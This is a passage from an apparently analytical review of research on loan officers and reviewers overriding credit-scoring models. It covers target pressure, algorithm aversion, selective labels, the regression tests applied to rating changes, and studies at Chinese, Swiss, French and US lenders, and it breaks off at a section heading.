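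The third indicator measures target pressure. The number of loans an officer approves is an important part of the company's evaluation, and a large screen in the meeting room shows everyone's progress in real time. An officer counts as under pressure if, at the time of an approval, they have approved fewer loans that day than colleagues had averaged by the same point in the previous week. Officers contributed 0.64 points less when under pressure. Because pressure applied to 55% of loans and a shared home province to only 5%, pressure cost the company about 0.35 points on the average loan, compared with 0.06 for a shared province. In the test using logarithms, loans approved under pressure earned about 9% less.

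An officer may also fall behind colleagues because a difficult application takes longer to approve. The officer's lower contribution could then reflect the difficulty of the loan instead of a rush to catch up.

### Algorithm aversion and fatigue

The largest effect in the table is for borrowers who already had loans from other institutions. The April version treats this as a sign of algorithm aversion, since the model is better than a person at judging how several debts affect a borrower's ability to repay, and an officer who overrides it is rejecting good advice. The December draft used the same indicator to measure the complexity of the application. Evidence of the model's accuracy might persuade an officer who distrusts it, but an officer who can't assess several debts at once needs simpler cases or less discretion.

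A third possible explanation is the way the effect is calculated. Officers may have offered smaller lines to people who already owed money elsewhere. If those borrowers repaid, the measure would count this caution as a loss. The effect shrinks from −1.44 to −0.57 points when the calculation no longer ties the amount drawn to the size of the line, so smaller lines may explain much of it.

A more direct sign of algorithm aversion is an officer asking for hard information the model has already processed. The researchers quote the view that people with more than ten years' experience judge better than the model. Such requests are associated with a contribution 0.48 points lower when they are the only indicator in the regression, but the difference is smaller and statistically insignificant once the other indicators are included. An officer might also ask for the data again because something in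 the interview didn't match it, which would be good practice.

The indicators of fatigue had small effects. Officers contributed 0.24 points less between 10 and 11 in the morning and between 4 and 5 in the afternoon, when they approved the most loans, and 0.34 points less around national holidays. Neither effect is significant in the third column. The effect of the busy hours may reflect haste, since people are not usually tired at ten in the morning. The December draft used the half hour before the company's free dinner as a sign of fatigue and the last hour on Fridays as a sign of pressure to meet targets. Neither was significant once all the indicators were in the same regression.

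The researchers replaced or redefined five indicators between the drafts, which makes it more likely that some of the weaker results are due to chance. All twelve indicators, together with controls for month, industry and officer, explain only 3% of the variation in officers' contributions.

### Adding loan quality to the evaluation

Until July 2024, the company paid officers a salary and a bonus but had no formal policy for evaluating them. On 1 July, it began evaluating each officer on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months, weighted equally. Chen and colleagues compare the two halves of the year. The table shows the indicators whose effects changed significantly at the 5% level.

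| Indicator | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Note on family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Busy hour | 0.00 | −0.60 |

The losses associated with a shared province and remote customer officers fell by more than three quarters. Officers who would now suffer for a bad loan had less reason to do favours and more reason to check what distant colleagues told them. Notes about family support also became more valuable, perhaps because officers wrote them more carefully.

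But the effects of pressure, other loans and busy hours got worse under the new policy. The researchers suggest that assessing quality is more demanding, so officers tire sooner and make more mistakes in difficult cases. Fatigue doesn't fully explain why being behind colleagues did more harm. The policy still gave half its weight to the number of approvals, and if each decision took longer, an officer who fell behind had more work to rush through.

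All the officers came under the new policy on the same day, so the comparison can't separate the policy's effect from anything else that changed during 2024. For example, the officers were new to the job and had more experience by the second half of the year. Experiments that vary officers' pay at random avoid this problem.

Another difficulty is that Chen and colleagues excluded 6,791 loans, almost a quarter of those approved in 2024, because the borrowers still had unfinished drawings when the researchers collected the data. The average approved term was nearly 25 months, and the first draft appeared in December 2025, so a line of credit from late 2024 could appear in the sample only if the borrower had finished with it fairly quickly. The sample contains 11,375 loans from the first half of the year and 7,115 from the second, and the second group probably includes a larger share of borrowers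 who repaid early. The figures also show only how each indicator's effect changed, not whether the new policy raised the company's profit.

### Default risk and missing refusals

Liu discussed the work of Chen and colleagues at a conference in May 2026 and objected mainly that the calculation gives a borrower the same default risk on the model's terms as on the officer's. If that were true, the model's choice of amount, rate and term would carry no information about default, and there would be little reason to have such a model.

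The assumption matters most when a borrower defaults because the officer lent too much. Suppose the model recommends 100,000 yuan and the officer approves 200,000. The borrower draws it all and can't keep up with the payments, and the company loses half the money. The calculation assigns a loss of 50,000 to the model's smaller loan, so the officer appears to have cost the company another 50,000. But if the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan at a profit of 9,000, the officer's decision cost the company 109,000.

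The error could also favour the model. The model's loans were smaller, which should make default less likely. But they were more expensive and had to be repaid sooner, which should make default more likely. Liu's study found that larger loans, if anything, slightly raised the share that borrowers repaid. So the direction of the error is uncertain, both for the average and for any single loan.

Chen and colleagues respond that the assumption is most plausible for safe borrowers, and that their results change little when they drop loans with late payments. The negative effects of personal ties, pressure and other loans hold up in this test, but the soft-information effects all lose significance at the 5% level. The test also removes the loans on which officers could have done the most harm.

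The remaining problem is selective labels. The data contain no rejected applications, so the study can't evaluate rejecting overrides at all.

Liu thinks this probably exaggerates the benefits of soft information, because the notes record favourable facts about applicants whom officers had already decided to approve. Liu also thinks the estimates may understate the harm from agency problems, because the data include the loans that lenient officers give to doubtful applicants but leave out refusals, which come mainly from stricter officers.

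The company's existing records could settle some of this. Liu suggests counting the applications that the model approved and the officers refused. If they make up less than 5% of the total, their absence matters little, but at 20% or 30% the results would need much stronger caveats. The company also has the model's risk score for each applicant, so researchers could compare borrowers just above and just below the cut-off.

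Liu also recommends using actual loan outcomes, such as late payments, instead of a calculated profit. Too few loans ended with principal the company could not collect for the researchers to study them separately. But 2,977 borrowers, or 16% of the sample, were at least ten days late. That is enough to test whether borrowers whose officers lent them more than the model recommended were more likely to fall behind than others with the same risk score.

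## Microloan reviewers shown more data and the model's reasons

In field experiments at an Asian microloan company, application reviewers improved on a credit model most clearly when they saw both a detailed file on the applicant and the model's reasons for its recommendation. Then 3.1% of loans defaulted, compared with 5.2% when the model decided alone, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025). *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) found that reviewers improved on the model only when they had both the file and the reasons. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) found that reviewers and the model together did better in every condition tested, provided that the reviewers disagreed at the right times.

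### A file of 12 facts or about 70

Reviewers worked from one of two files. The short one had 12 facts that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payments to other microlenders. The long one added about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, online shopping, phone use, spending on gaming cards, and how often the applicant went to cinemas, malls, hospitals and schools.

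Lu and Zhang also compared a reviewer alone, the model alone, and the two together, with the model's reasons either hidden or shown. The design draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking. The researchers expected a long file to make the task hard enough to require analysis, and the model's reasons to give reviewers an example to follow.

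| How the company decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Before it used AI | 12.8% |
| Reviewers alone, long file | 10.6% |
| Model alone, long file | 5.2% |
| Reviewers and model, long file, reasons shown | 3.1% |

When reviewers had the short file, the model's advice, given with its reasons, lowered the default rate by 2.5 points compared with reviewers working alone. But Lu and Zhang found that reviewers with short files did not improve on the model's own decisions, even when they saw its reasons.

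The W. P. Carey School of Business suggests that the rate fell from 12.8% to 10.6% because reviewers thought harder about a longer file. The extra facts themselves could also have helped, and the 12.8% comes from an earlier period, when applicants and economic conditions may have been different. The model gained much more from the longer file than the reviewers did. Liu's loan officers likewise used only a fraction of the facts in their files.

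The gap between 5.2% and 3.1% is a relative reduction of 40%, which Lu and Zhang describe as significant. If loans were independent, a gap of that size would be statistically significant at the 5% level with about 700 loans in each group. But loans decided by the same person aren't fully independent, because one unusually careful reviewer can improve a whole group's record, so the number of reviewers also matters.

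### The same default rate can mean a profit or a loss

The school gives no approval rates, so we can't tell from the default rates whether the company earned more. Suppose the model alone approves 1,000 applicants, and the lender gains 1,200 on each repaid loan and loses 4,800 on each default.

| Who decides | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% | 888,000 |
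| With reviewers, same number of loans | 1,000 | 31 | 3.1% | 1,014,000 |
| With reviewers, 10% fewer loans | 900 | 28 | 3.1% | 912,000 |
| With reviewers, 20% fewer loans | 800 | 25 | 3.1% | 810,000 |

The reviewers add 126,000 if they approve as many applicants as the model, but cost the lender 78,000 if they approve a fifth fewer. Their pay could affect how many they approve. A company that judged reviewers only on defaults would give them a reason to refuse any applicant they doubted.

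In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview about *The Power of Disagreement*, Lu says that collaboration between reviewers and the model reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. This is some evidence that the reviewers did not simply refuse more people. Lu attributes the improvement to a relatively small set of cases in which reviewers corrected the model.

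Fewer wrongful refusals can't by themselves explain a default rate of 3.1%. If the number of defaults stayed at 52, reviewers would have to find another 677 good borrowers to bring the rate down that far, which is not a small set of cases. So if Lu's description applies to the same decisions as the school's figures, the reviewers must also have refused some applicants who would have defaulted. Refusing about 45 applicants whom the model had approved would be enough if half of them would have defaulted. That would be remarkably accurate, since only about one in twenty of the applicants the model approved defaulted.

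Counting wrongful refusals also runs into the selective labels problem, unless the company lent to every applicant during the experiment regardless of what the reviewers decided. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar records, which is less risky when reviewers only read a file than when officers interview applicants. Lu does not say in the interview which method the researchers used, so the claim about wrongful refusals is harder to assess than the default rates.

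### Why the two papers seem to disagree

In both papers, reviewers see either limited or rich information, with the model's reasons either hidden or visible. The papers also share two authors and a research grant, and *The Power of Disagreement* cites *1 + 1 > 2?*. They may well use data from the same experiment, although the common design and grant don't prove it. Treating them as two independent confirmations that reviewers can improve on a model would therefore be unsafe.

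The two studies' main results look incompatible. Lu and Zhang found that reviewers lowered the model's default rate only when they had both the long file and the model's reasons. But according to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Wang, Zhang and Lu found that people and the model together did better than either alone in all four scenarios.

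The papers may be measuring different things. Lu and Zhang report default rates, whereas Lu's account of *The Power of Disagreement* covers both bad approvals and wrongful refusals. Suppose a model approves 600 applicants, of whom 31 default, and refuses 400, of whom 200 would have repaid. If reviewers then approve 40 of the refused applicants and 37 of them repay, the default rate rises from 5.2% to 5.3%, but wrongful refusals fall from 200 to 163.

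| | Model alone | With reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved borrowers who default | 31 | 34 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 200 | 163 |
| Total errors | 231 | 197 |
| Default rate | 5.2% | 5.3% |

The reviewers reduced errors but not the default rate. On the terms used above, the 40 additional loans earn the lender 30,000, so the reduction in errors did raise profit.

The difference could also be statistical. Reviewers may have improved slightly on the model in all four scenarios, but by enough to be statistically significant in only one. Wang, Zhang and Lu do report that the benefit of collaboration varied across the scenarios.

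### When a model's reasons contradict each other

*The Power of Disagreement* traces well-timed overrides to "self-contradiction", which occurs when the factors behind a model's recommendation are inconsistent with one another. Here is an invented example. A lender refuses applicants whose predicted default risk is above 15%. The model recommends refusing a woman whose file lists a hospital as her employer, and gives these reasons:

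| Reason | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Starting point for an average applicant | 12% |
| Very frequent visits to a hospital | +12 points |
| Travels to the same workplace on most days | −4 points |
| Large loan relative to income | +3 points |
| Repaid other microlenders on time | −2 points |
| Predicted risk | 21% |

The model has counted the same trips twice, once as a sign of illness and once as a sign of steady work. A reviewer who notices this can stop treating the hospital visits as a warning. Without those 12 points, her predicted risk is 9%, so the reviewer has a good case for overriding the model and approving the loan.

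The example also shows why the long file and the reasons might work only together. With the short file, neither the model nor the reviewer would know about the hospital visits. With the long file but no reasons, the reviewer would see a recommendation to refuse and would have to find one mistaken inference among 70 facts. Lu and Zhang similarly conclude that the combination led reviewers to connect new facts with others they had overlooked. They report that this corrected some of the model's mistakes and narrowed gender gaps.

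In this explanation, the reviewers add value by using hard information, which is surprising because the officers in Liu's study handled hard information far worse than a model did. But Liu's officers had to decide how much weight to give each of dozens of facts, whereas these reviewers started with the model's weights and looked for something that didn't make sense. They could do this using everyday knowledge, such as the fact that hospital staff go to hospitals every day, without needing statistics.

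The model's reasons may look contradictory even when its prediction is sound, because a model built from decision trees can learn that the same fact means different things for different people. A short list of reasons also simplifies how the model reached its result, so subtracting 12 points is only a rough correction.

The researchers varied the data and the display of reasons but did not assign contradictions to applications at random, so it is unclear whether the contradictions themselves had an effect. Contradictory reasons may only mark applications that are difficult for the model, and any prompt to look at those again might have worked as well. A lender could test this by flagging some applications for contradictory reasons and others for a predicted risk close to the cut-off.

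### Why frequent disagreement did harm

The microloan company's model was very accurate, so a reviewer who disagreed with it without a good reason would usually be wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer overrides the most suspicious recommendations first.

| Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
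| First 40 | 28 | 12 | 84 |
| Next 60 | 24 | 36 | 96 |
| Next 100 | 15 | 85 | 166 |

The first 40 overrides help because the model was wrong in more than half of those cases. The next 60 undo most of the benefit, even though the model was still wrong in those cases four times as often as it is on average. After 200 overrides, the decisions are much worse than the model's. Wang, Zhang and Lu found a nonlinear relationship of this general kind, and Lu confirms in the interview that too much disagreement with the model made decisions worse.

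Whether an override raises profit depends on the break-even default rate, not on whether the applicant is more likely than not to default. If that rate is 20%, approving an applicant the model would reject raises profit only if the chance of repayment is above 80%, while rejecting an applicant the model would approve raises profit if the chance of default is above 20%. A reviewer therefore needs much stronger evidence to approve an applicant against the model's advice than to reject one.

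According to Arizona State University, reviewers who could see the model's reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but they chose their overrides better. Differences between how the reviewers and the model made decisions led to more disagreement without making the collaboration more valuable. For example, a reviewer who distrusts people who have recently moved house will often disagree with a model that does not treat moving as a risk, but if the model is right, those overrides only add errors. Reviewers can also fail by never disagreeing. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a formal model and an experiment with 181 recruiters to argue that people have less reason to stay attentive as an algorithm improves.

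### Averaging an estimate with the model's

Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, offer an explanation for badly chosen overrides that requires neither bias against algorithms nor a conflict of interest. They propose that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the model's, and use roughly the same weight whether or not they know something the model doesn't. If h is the person's estimate, m is the model's and w is the weight the person gives to their own, then

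combined estimate = w × h + (1 − w) × m.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for each of two applicants, and a loan officer thinks the risk is 40% for both. The officer knows that the first applicant is about to lose their job, and that applicant's true risk is 40%. The officer has only a bad feeling about the second applicant, whose true risk is 10%.

| Weight on the officer's estimate | Combined estimate | Error for the first applicant | Error for the second applicant |
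|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30 points | 0 |
| 25% | 17.5% | 22.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 25% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 100% | 40% | 0 | 30 points |

If the lender's cut-off is a 20% risk, an officer who gives their own estimate a weight of 25% approves both applicants. The adjustment for the coming job loss is in the right direction but too small to change the decision. An officer who uses a weight of 50% refuses both, including the good borrower. No fixed weight produces the right decision for both applicants, because the model's and the officer's estimates are the same for each and only the reason behind the officer's estimate differs.

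Officers with valuable private information can therefore do worse than the model. If an officer has such information about one applicant in ten, and the other nine are like the second applicant, the officer's average error is 15 points with a weight of 50% and 9 points with a weight of 25%, compared with 3 points for the model. An officer who used their own estimate for the one applicant and the model's for the other nine would make no errors.

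Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the theory in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a fixed weight, which increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%, even though they could not see how it used them. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of private information reduced errors by 34%. The participants were forecasting sales, so the percentages may not apply to lending.

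Both remedies would be easy for a lender to try. Officers at the Zhejiang lender sometimes asked applicants for hard information that the model had already used. With a list of the model's inputs, they might have realized that this was unlikely to add anything. The other remedy resembles an instruction in the slider experiment, where the credit network told suppliers to move the slider if they had private information about a customer. An officer who follows that rule starts with the model's 10% and changes it only if they have information that the model didn't use.

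Overlapping information causes a related problem. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who imperfectly combines private information with an AI system's recommendation. The benefit of the advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. The paper also covers correlation neglect, which means treating related pieces of evidence as independent.

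For example, suppose an applicant would have a 10% risk of default, or odds of 1 to 9, but a recent late payment triples those odds to 3 to 9, a risk of 25%. The model takes the late payment into account and predicts 25%. An officer who sees this prediction, notices the late payment in the file and adjusts for it again would triple the odds to 9 to 9, a risk of 50%. If the lender breaks even at a 30% default rate, the officer would refuse a profitable loan. Displaying the model's reasons could prevent this mistake by showing that the prediction already includes the late payment.

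### Reasons may crowd out private knowledge

Showing people a model's reasons can also make them too deferential. In a preregistered experiment with 752 participants, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) found that people who saw an AI system's reasoning trusted it more but made less use of knowledge that only they had (*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*).

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the microloan results. The microloan reviewers seem to have helped by using the model's reasons to find mistakes in how it had used the file. Officers who interview applicants have more private knowledge that they might disregard. An officer at the Zhejiang lender who has just learned that a client's son will help with the interest might set that aside after reading a convincing list of reasons for refusal. A lender that wants to benefit from both the interviews and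 the model's reasons could have its officers write down what they learned in the interview before they see the reasons, then compare their overrides with those of officers who see the reasons first.

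## Whether changes to a credit score predict default better than the score alone

When a lender lets its staff change credit scores, researchers can compare the changes with defaults on the loans it made to check whether they helped predict defaults better than the score alone. The results are mixed. Soft information improved predictions at a small French bank, and at LendingClub, a US lending platform, the interest-rate changes that followed a human review predicted defaults that the algorithm had not predicted. But at nine Swiss banks, officers' changes to small firms' ratings did little to predict how the loans performed.

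### What the regression measures

Let s be the model's rating of a borrower, with each notch up meaning more risk, and let d be the number of notches by which an officer raised or lowered it. Researchers fit an equation such as

log odds of default = a + b × s + c × d.

The coefficient b measures how much riskier borrowers are when the model rates them one notch higher. The coefficient c measures how much riskier they are when the officer's change is one notch higher and the model's rating is the same. If c is zero, the officers' changes add nothing to the score's prediction of default. If it is positive, borrowers whom officers marked as riskier defaulted more often than others with the same model rating.

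Accepting officers' changes can make a lender's ratings less accurate, even when borrowers marked riskier do default more often than others with the same score. This is because the final rating gives a notch from the officer the same weight as a notch from the model. Suppose a notch from the model corresponds to 2 percentage points of default risk, and borrowers whom officers marked one notch riskier default 0.5 points more often than others with the same score. The final rating would overstate these borrowers' risk by 1.5 points, while the score alone would understate it by only 0.5.

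In general, a change of d notches leaves an error of (b − c)d if the lender accepts it and cd if the lender ignores it, so accepting it is better only if c is more than half of b. When c is positive but less than half of b, the officers' changes contain some information but are too large, and the lender would do best to keep only a fraction c / b of each change, which is a quarter in the example. A study that reports only that c is statistically significant doesn't show whether accepting the changes is better than ignoring them.

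### When the change also alters the loan

The regression treats the officer's change to the rating as a forecast of default, but the change often also alters the interest rate or loan amount, and either can affect whether the borrower repays.

Suppose reviewers randomly pick half of a group of identical borrowers and raise that half's interest rates by 5 percentage points. Najafzadeh Khoei estimates that each additional point of interest on a car loan raises the default rate by 0.41 points, so the chosen half's default rate would be about 2 points higher. In the regression, the reviewers would appear to have foreseen the extra defaults, when in fact they had caused them. Higher rates can also change who takes the loan, because borrowers with better offers go elsewhere.

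When officers change the loan amount, they can hide what they know about a borrower's risk. Suppose the model estimates a borrower's risk of default at 10%, and an officer correctly sees that it is 20% and halves the loan. If the smaller payments bring the risk back down to 10%, the borrower will be no more likely to default than others with the same score, and c will be zero.

Adding the final interest rate and loan amount to the equation doesn't solve the problem, because officers set both based partly on what they know. Better evidence comes from lenders whose ratings don't affect loan terms, or from events that change interest rates for reasons unrelated to the individual borrower.

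### Soft information and discretionary approvals

The most favourable result comes from a bank whose borrowers were hard for outsiders to assess. Cornée studied 389 small loans that a French social bank had made, mainly to social enterprises. Including soft information, especially about the quality of a firm's management, improved predictions of default. Comparing this result with earlier studies, Cornée finds that soft information is more valuable relative to hard information when borrowers are harder to assess. The slider experiment is consistent with this, since its gains came from private firms with no social media accounts.

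The French bank still benefited after subtracting the cost of collecting the information, but the benefit was moderate. The sample is also small. If one borrower in ten defaulted, it would contain only 39 defaults from which to estimate the value of several kinds of information. Soft information that helps when a statistician chooses its weight may also not help when a loan officer chooses it.

*Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) examined approvals rather than ratings. Loan officers used discretion widely, particularly for existing customers and those of medium credit quality. They relied on soft information mainly for people with no credit history, such as younger customers. For customers with a history, they relied mainly on hard information that a model could also use, such as heavy use of a credit line.

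Steffen and colleagues found no evidence that loans approved through discretion performed differently from other loans. The implication depends on which loans are being compared. Suppose a score predicts that 3% of applicants above the cut-off and 6% of those just below it will default, and officers approve some of the applicants below.

| Default rate of the officers' approvals | Compared with all other loans | Compared with the score's prediction |
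|---|---|---|
| 3% | The same | Half as high |
| 6% | Twice as high | The same |

If the loans that officers chose performed as well as all other loans (top row), the officers chose well, unless the score exaggerates the difference between applicants near the cut-off. If those loans performed only as well as loans to borrowers with the same scores (bottom row), the officers did no better than choosing at random.

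A single estimate for all officers can also hide large differences in how well they use what they know. In *Making Sense of Soft Information*, Campbell (2018) used internal reports from a large federal credit union and found that relying on soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy, before weekends, around national holidays, when officers had previously worked in sales, and when officer and borrower had an identity in common. At the Zhejiang lender, busy hours, holidays and a shared home province were also associated with smaller contributions from officers. If changes are informative on quiet days but misleading on busy ones, c could average out near zero, and a lender that banned overrides on that basis would lose the informative ones.

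### Swiss officers who reversed rating changes

Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2012), in *Information or Insurance*, asked whether loan officers change ratings to add what they know about the borrower or to protect the client from swings in interest rates. They studied 6,669 credit assessments of 3,542 small businesses, made between 2006 and 2011 by nine Swiss banks using the same rating model. The officers' changes had limited power to predict how the loans later performed, so Brown and colleagues concluded that knowledge of the borrower explained only part of why officers changed ratings.

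A later version of *Information or Insurance*, which covers 3,756 firms, examines the changes more closely. The banks' model first combined seven financial ratios with the firm's age and any past defaults. The officer then graded seven aspects of the firm and its industry as bad, average or good. The model combined these inputs into a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), which the officer could override if they gave a reason.

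The grades were a less conspicuous way to change a rating than an override. Nobody told the officers how the model weighted their answers, but they could try different ones and see the resulting rating before saving it. The researchers therefore count changed grades and overrides together. They first calculate what the rating would have been with the new accounts and the officer's old grades, and then split the total change into two parts:

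new rating − old rating = rating shock + discretion.

Suppose a firm had a rating of 6 last year, and its new accounts combined with last year's grades give a 4. The rating shock is then −2. If the officer proposes a 5, discretion is +1, and the officer has reversed half of the shock.

New accounts would have lowered the ratings of 24% of firms and raised those of 25%. On average, officers reversed about 18% of these shocks, about as much for rises as for falls. An officer who knew a client well would reverse the shocks that were about to fade and leave the lasting ones alone. A test of this used 1,027 firms that had a rating shock and a third assessment. By the third assessment, the shock had partly or fully faded in 46% of cases.

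| Type of rating shock | Share reversed by officers |
|---|---|
| Temporary | 22% |
| Lasting | 20% |
| Fall while the firm's industry did well | 21% |
| Fall while the firm's industry did badly | 23% |
| Rise while the firm's industry did badly | 19% |
| Rise while the firm's industry did well | 15% |
| At the bank where ratings did not affect interest rates | 7% |
| At banks with their own risk-based pricing | 16% |
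| At banks that used the rating provider's pricing tool | 23% |

Officers reversed lasting shocks about as often as temporary ones. They also weren't significantly more likely to reverse shocks specific to the firm, which they might know something about, than shocks to its whole industry. Officers at banks that had used the model for more than 21 months reversed roughly 30% of shocks, compared with 14% at other banks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Officers at the more experienced banks were also no better at picking out the temporary shocks.

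The last three rows suggest that officers considered interest rates when they changed ratings. But officers who wanted to please clients, or to stop them from moving to another bank, would have let rating increases stand. These officers reversed part of the increases, which denied clients some of the benefit of better accounts. This looks more like insurance, in which clients pay a little more in good years and a little less in bad ones. Insurance should matter most to firms with low ratings, because a one-notch change affects their interest rates most, yet the researchers found no robust sign that officers smoothed those firms' ratings more. They conclude that officers probably disliked having to explain frequent price changes that they found hard to justify.

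The differences between banks are weaker evidence than they seem. Only one bank, with 369 firms in the sample, kept ratings and interest rates separate, and it may have differed from the others in many other ways. Well-informed officers would also try harder to correct a rating when it affected the client's loan. The comparison of temporary and lasting shocks is stronger evidence because officers with useful knowledge should have treated the two differently at any bank.

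Smoothing every rating could still improve predictions, even if the officer knows nothing about the client. Suppose that ratings fall by two notches at 100 firms, and that half of the firms recover fully within a year while the rest stay where they are. A model rating that reflects the full fall will be two notches too low a year later for the firms that recover. An officer who reverses half of every fall will be one notch out for every firm. If default depends on a firm's longer-run condition, the officer's changes will then predict default among firms with the same current model rating.

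A positive c may show only that the score overreacts to one year's accounts. A bank could get the same improvement by averaging two years of accounts, without giving loan officers discretion. Researchers can check this by adding last year's score to the regression and seeing whether the officer's change still predicts default.

### Human review at LendingClub

Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) report a result more favourable to human judgment in *Second Opinions*, a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML. They use LendingClub's data from 2007 to 2020, in which an algorithm priced the loans and staff verified some of the borrowers afterwards. Among borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, they compare those who had a human review with those who did not.

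Reviewed borrowers received significantly higher interest rates. The changes that Woo and colleagues attribute to reviewers also predicted default after controlling for the algorithm's rate. Both findings could reflect how LendingClub chose whom to review, and the second could also reflect higher rates causing defaults.

According to the abstract of *Second Opinions*, LendingClub randomly selected a subset of borrowers for verification. The poster adds that LendingClub did this even when it did not require an additional review, which implies that it did require one for some other borrowers. If the data include both randomly selected borrowers and those who required a review, the reviewed borrowers may have been riskier from the start.

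Suppose borrowers with a certain credit profile normally default 10% of the time. LendingClub reviews 1,000 of them, 300 chosen at random and 700 because their stated incomes look doubtful. If 16% of the doubtful group default, the default rate for all 1,000 will be 14.2%, even if the reviewers learn nothing and change nothing. Matching borrowers on credit profile can't remove this difference if the profile omits whatever raised the doubt. If LendingClub also charged the doubtful group higher interest rates, those rates would predict default without any skill on the reviewers' part.

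Elsewhere, the poster describes the variation as "quasi-random" and "plausibly exogenous", which are weaker claims than random selection. If LendingClub's own records show which reviews came from the lottery, researchers could use only those and be sure that selection was random. Otherwise, they could check whether reviewed and unreviewed borrowers differ in characteristics not used for matching.

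To test whether higher rates caused the defaults, Woo and colleagues use a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding as an instrument, because it changed interest rates for reasons unrelated to any one borrower's risk. Suppose borrowers whose rates rose by one point after a review have a default rate 1.5 points higher than others. If a one-point rise due to the funding shock raises the default rate by 0.4 points, the higher interest rate explains 0.4 of the 1.5 points, and the other 1.1 reflect risk that the reviewers detected. Woo and colleagues find that risk detected by reviewers accounts for most of the relationship between rate changes and default.

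This works only if the funding shock affected defaults solely through interest rates. A platform short of money may also become more selective. If LendingClub turned away riskier borrowers in 2016, that would have offset some of the defaults caused by higher rates. The researchers would then underestimate the effect of the rates and attribute too much to the reviewers. Higher rates may also have driven some borrowers away, which would have made the remaining mix riskier.

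The higher average rate for reviewed borrowers isn't by itself evidence that reviewers know something the algorithm doesn't. Woo and colleagues explain it partly with a model in which a reviewer loses more from setting a rate too low than from setting it too high. If the reviewer loses three times as much from a rate one point too low as from a rate one point too high, the reviewer should choose a rate that has a 75% chance of being high enough. A reviewer who is unsure about the algorithm's rate will therefore raise it even after learning nothing new. Only differences in how much reviewers raise the rate for different borrowers can show that they know something.

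This caution also makes reviewers likely to overshoot. If a borrower's additional risk justifies raising the interest rate by one percentage point and the reviewer raises it by three, the change predicts default, but the new rate is further from the right one than the algorithm's was.

Woo and colleagues believe that the reviewers had the same information as the algorithm and processed it differently. This is uncertain, because verification checks whether what a borrower has stated is true, and a payslip that doesn't match the stated income is a new fact. But it is also hard information, so LendingClub could feed the result of the check into its algorithm and have the algorithm set the new rate.

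### Whether a model can reproduce managers' ratings

If people improve on a score only by using recorded facts differently, a better model might learn to do the same. Harding and Vasconcelos tested whether machine learning could reproduce the final ratings that a large US bank's managers gave business borrowers. The bank's managers had changed the scorecard's rating in 45% of cases. The inputs included financial figures, the industry and type of loan, and recorded judgments on matters such as how a borrower's managers had responded to past difficulties.

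| Method | Ratings matched, with the scorecard's rating as an input | Ratings matched, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the scorecard | 54.8% | – |
| Logistic regression that drops weak predictors | 53.7% | 47.3% |
| Neural network | 93.4% | 90.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Random forest | 95.9% | 94.6% |

A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a random sample of the records, and assigns the rating they predict most often. Adding the qualitative judgments and categorical facts, such as industry, to the scorecard's rating and the financial figures improved the forest's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Harding and Vasconcelos suggest that the financial figures already reflect the qualitative judgments in complicated ways, and that the bank could assign ratings faster and more cheaply without managers.

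The test may have been too easy, however, because the model may have been tested on firms it had already seen in training. The data contain about eight ratings per firm on average, and more than 50 for some. Harding and Vasconcelos used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into five parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other four. They don't mention keeping all of a firm's ratings in the same part.

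Suppose a manager rated a manufacturer ten times and gave it an 11 each time, although the scorecard gave it a 9. If eight of those ratings are in the training data, the random forest can identify the firm by its total assets and industry and predict 11 for the other two. It hasn't learned why the manager thought the firm was risky, and it might do badly with a firm that wasn't in the training data.

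The results fit this explanation. The logistic regression, which can't easily memorise individual firms, did slightly worse than copying the scorecard, while the more flexible methods did far better. Even without the scorecard's rating and the financial figures, the random forest matched 85.3% of ratings. The results don't prove the explanation, because flexible methods may also be good at finding genuine combinations of facts. Harding and Vasconcelos could test this by setting aside every rating of a fifth of the firms and testing the model only on those.

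They also looked for managers whose ratings were unusually hard to predict, and attributed most of the deviations to a few managers. With the scorecard included, 14 of the 328 managers had prediction errors that differed significantly from the average at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce about 16. All 14 had larger errors than average, which chance wouldn't normally produce, though a few very large errors could. There isn't much evidence here that some managers had their own style.

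The random forest, fitted separately for each year, correctly predicted 91.2% of the managers' ratings in 2010 and 96.4% in 2018. The managers may have come to rely more on the scorecard, or the scorecard may have improved, leaving them less to correct. The data can't distinguish these explanations, which would have opposite implications for the value of the managers' earlier changes.

### Copying people's decisions and learning from repayment

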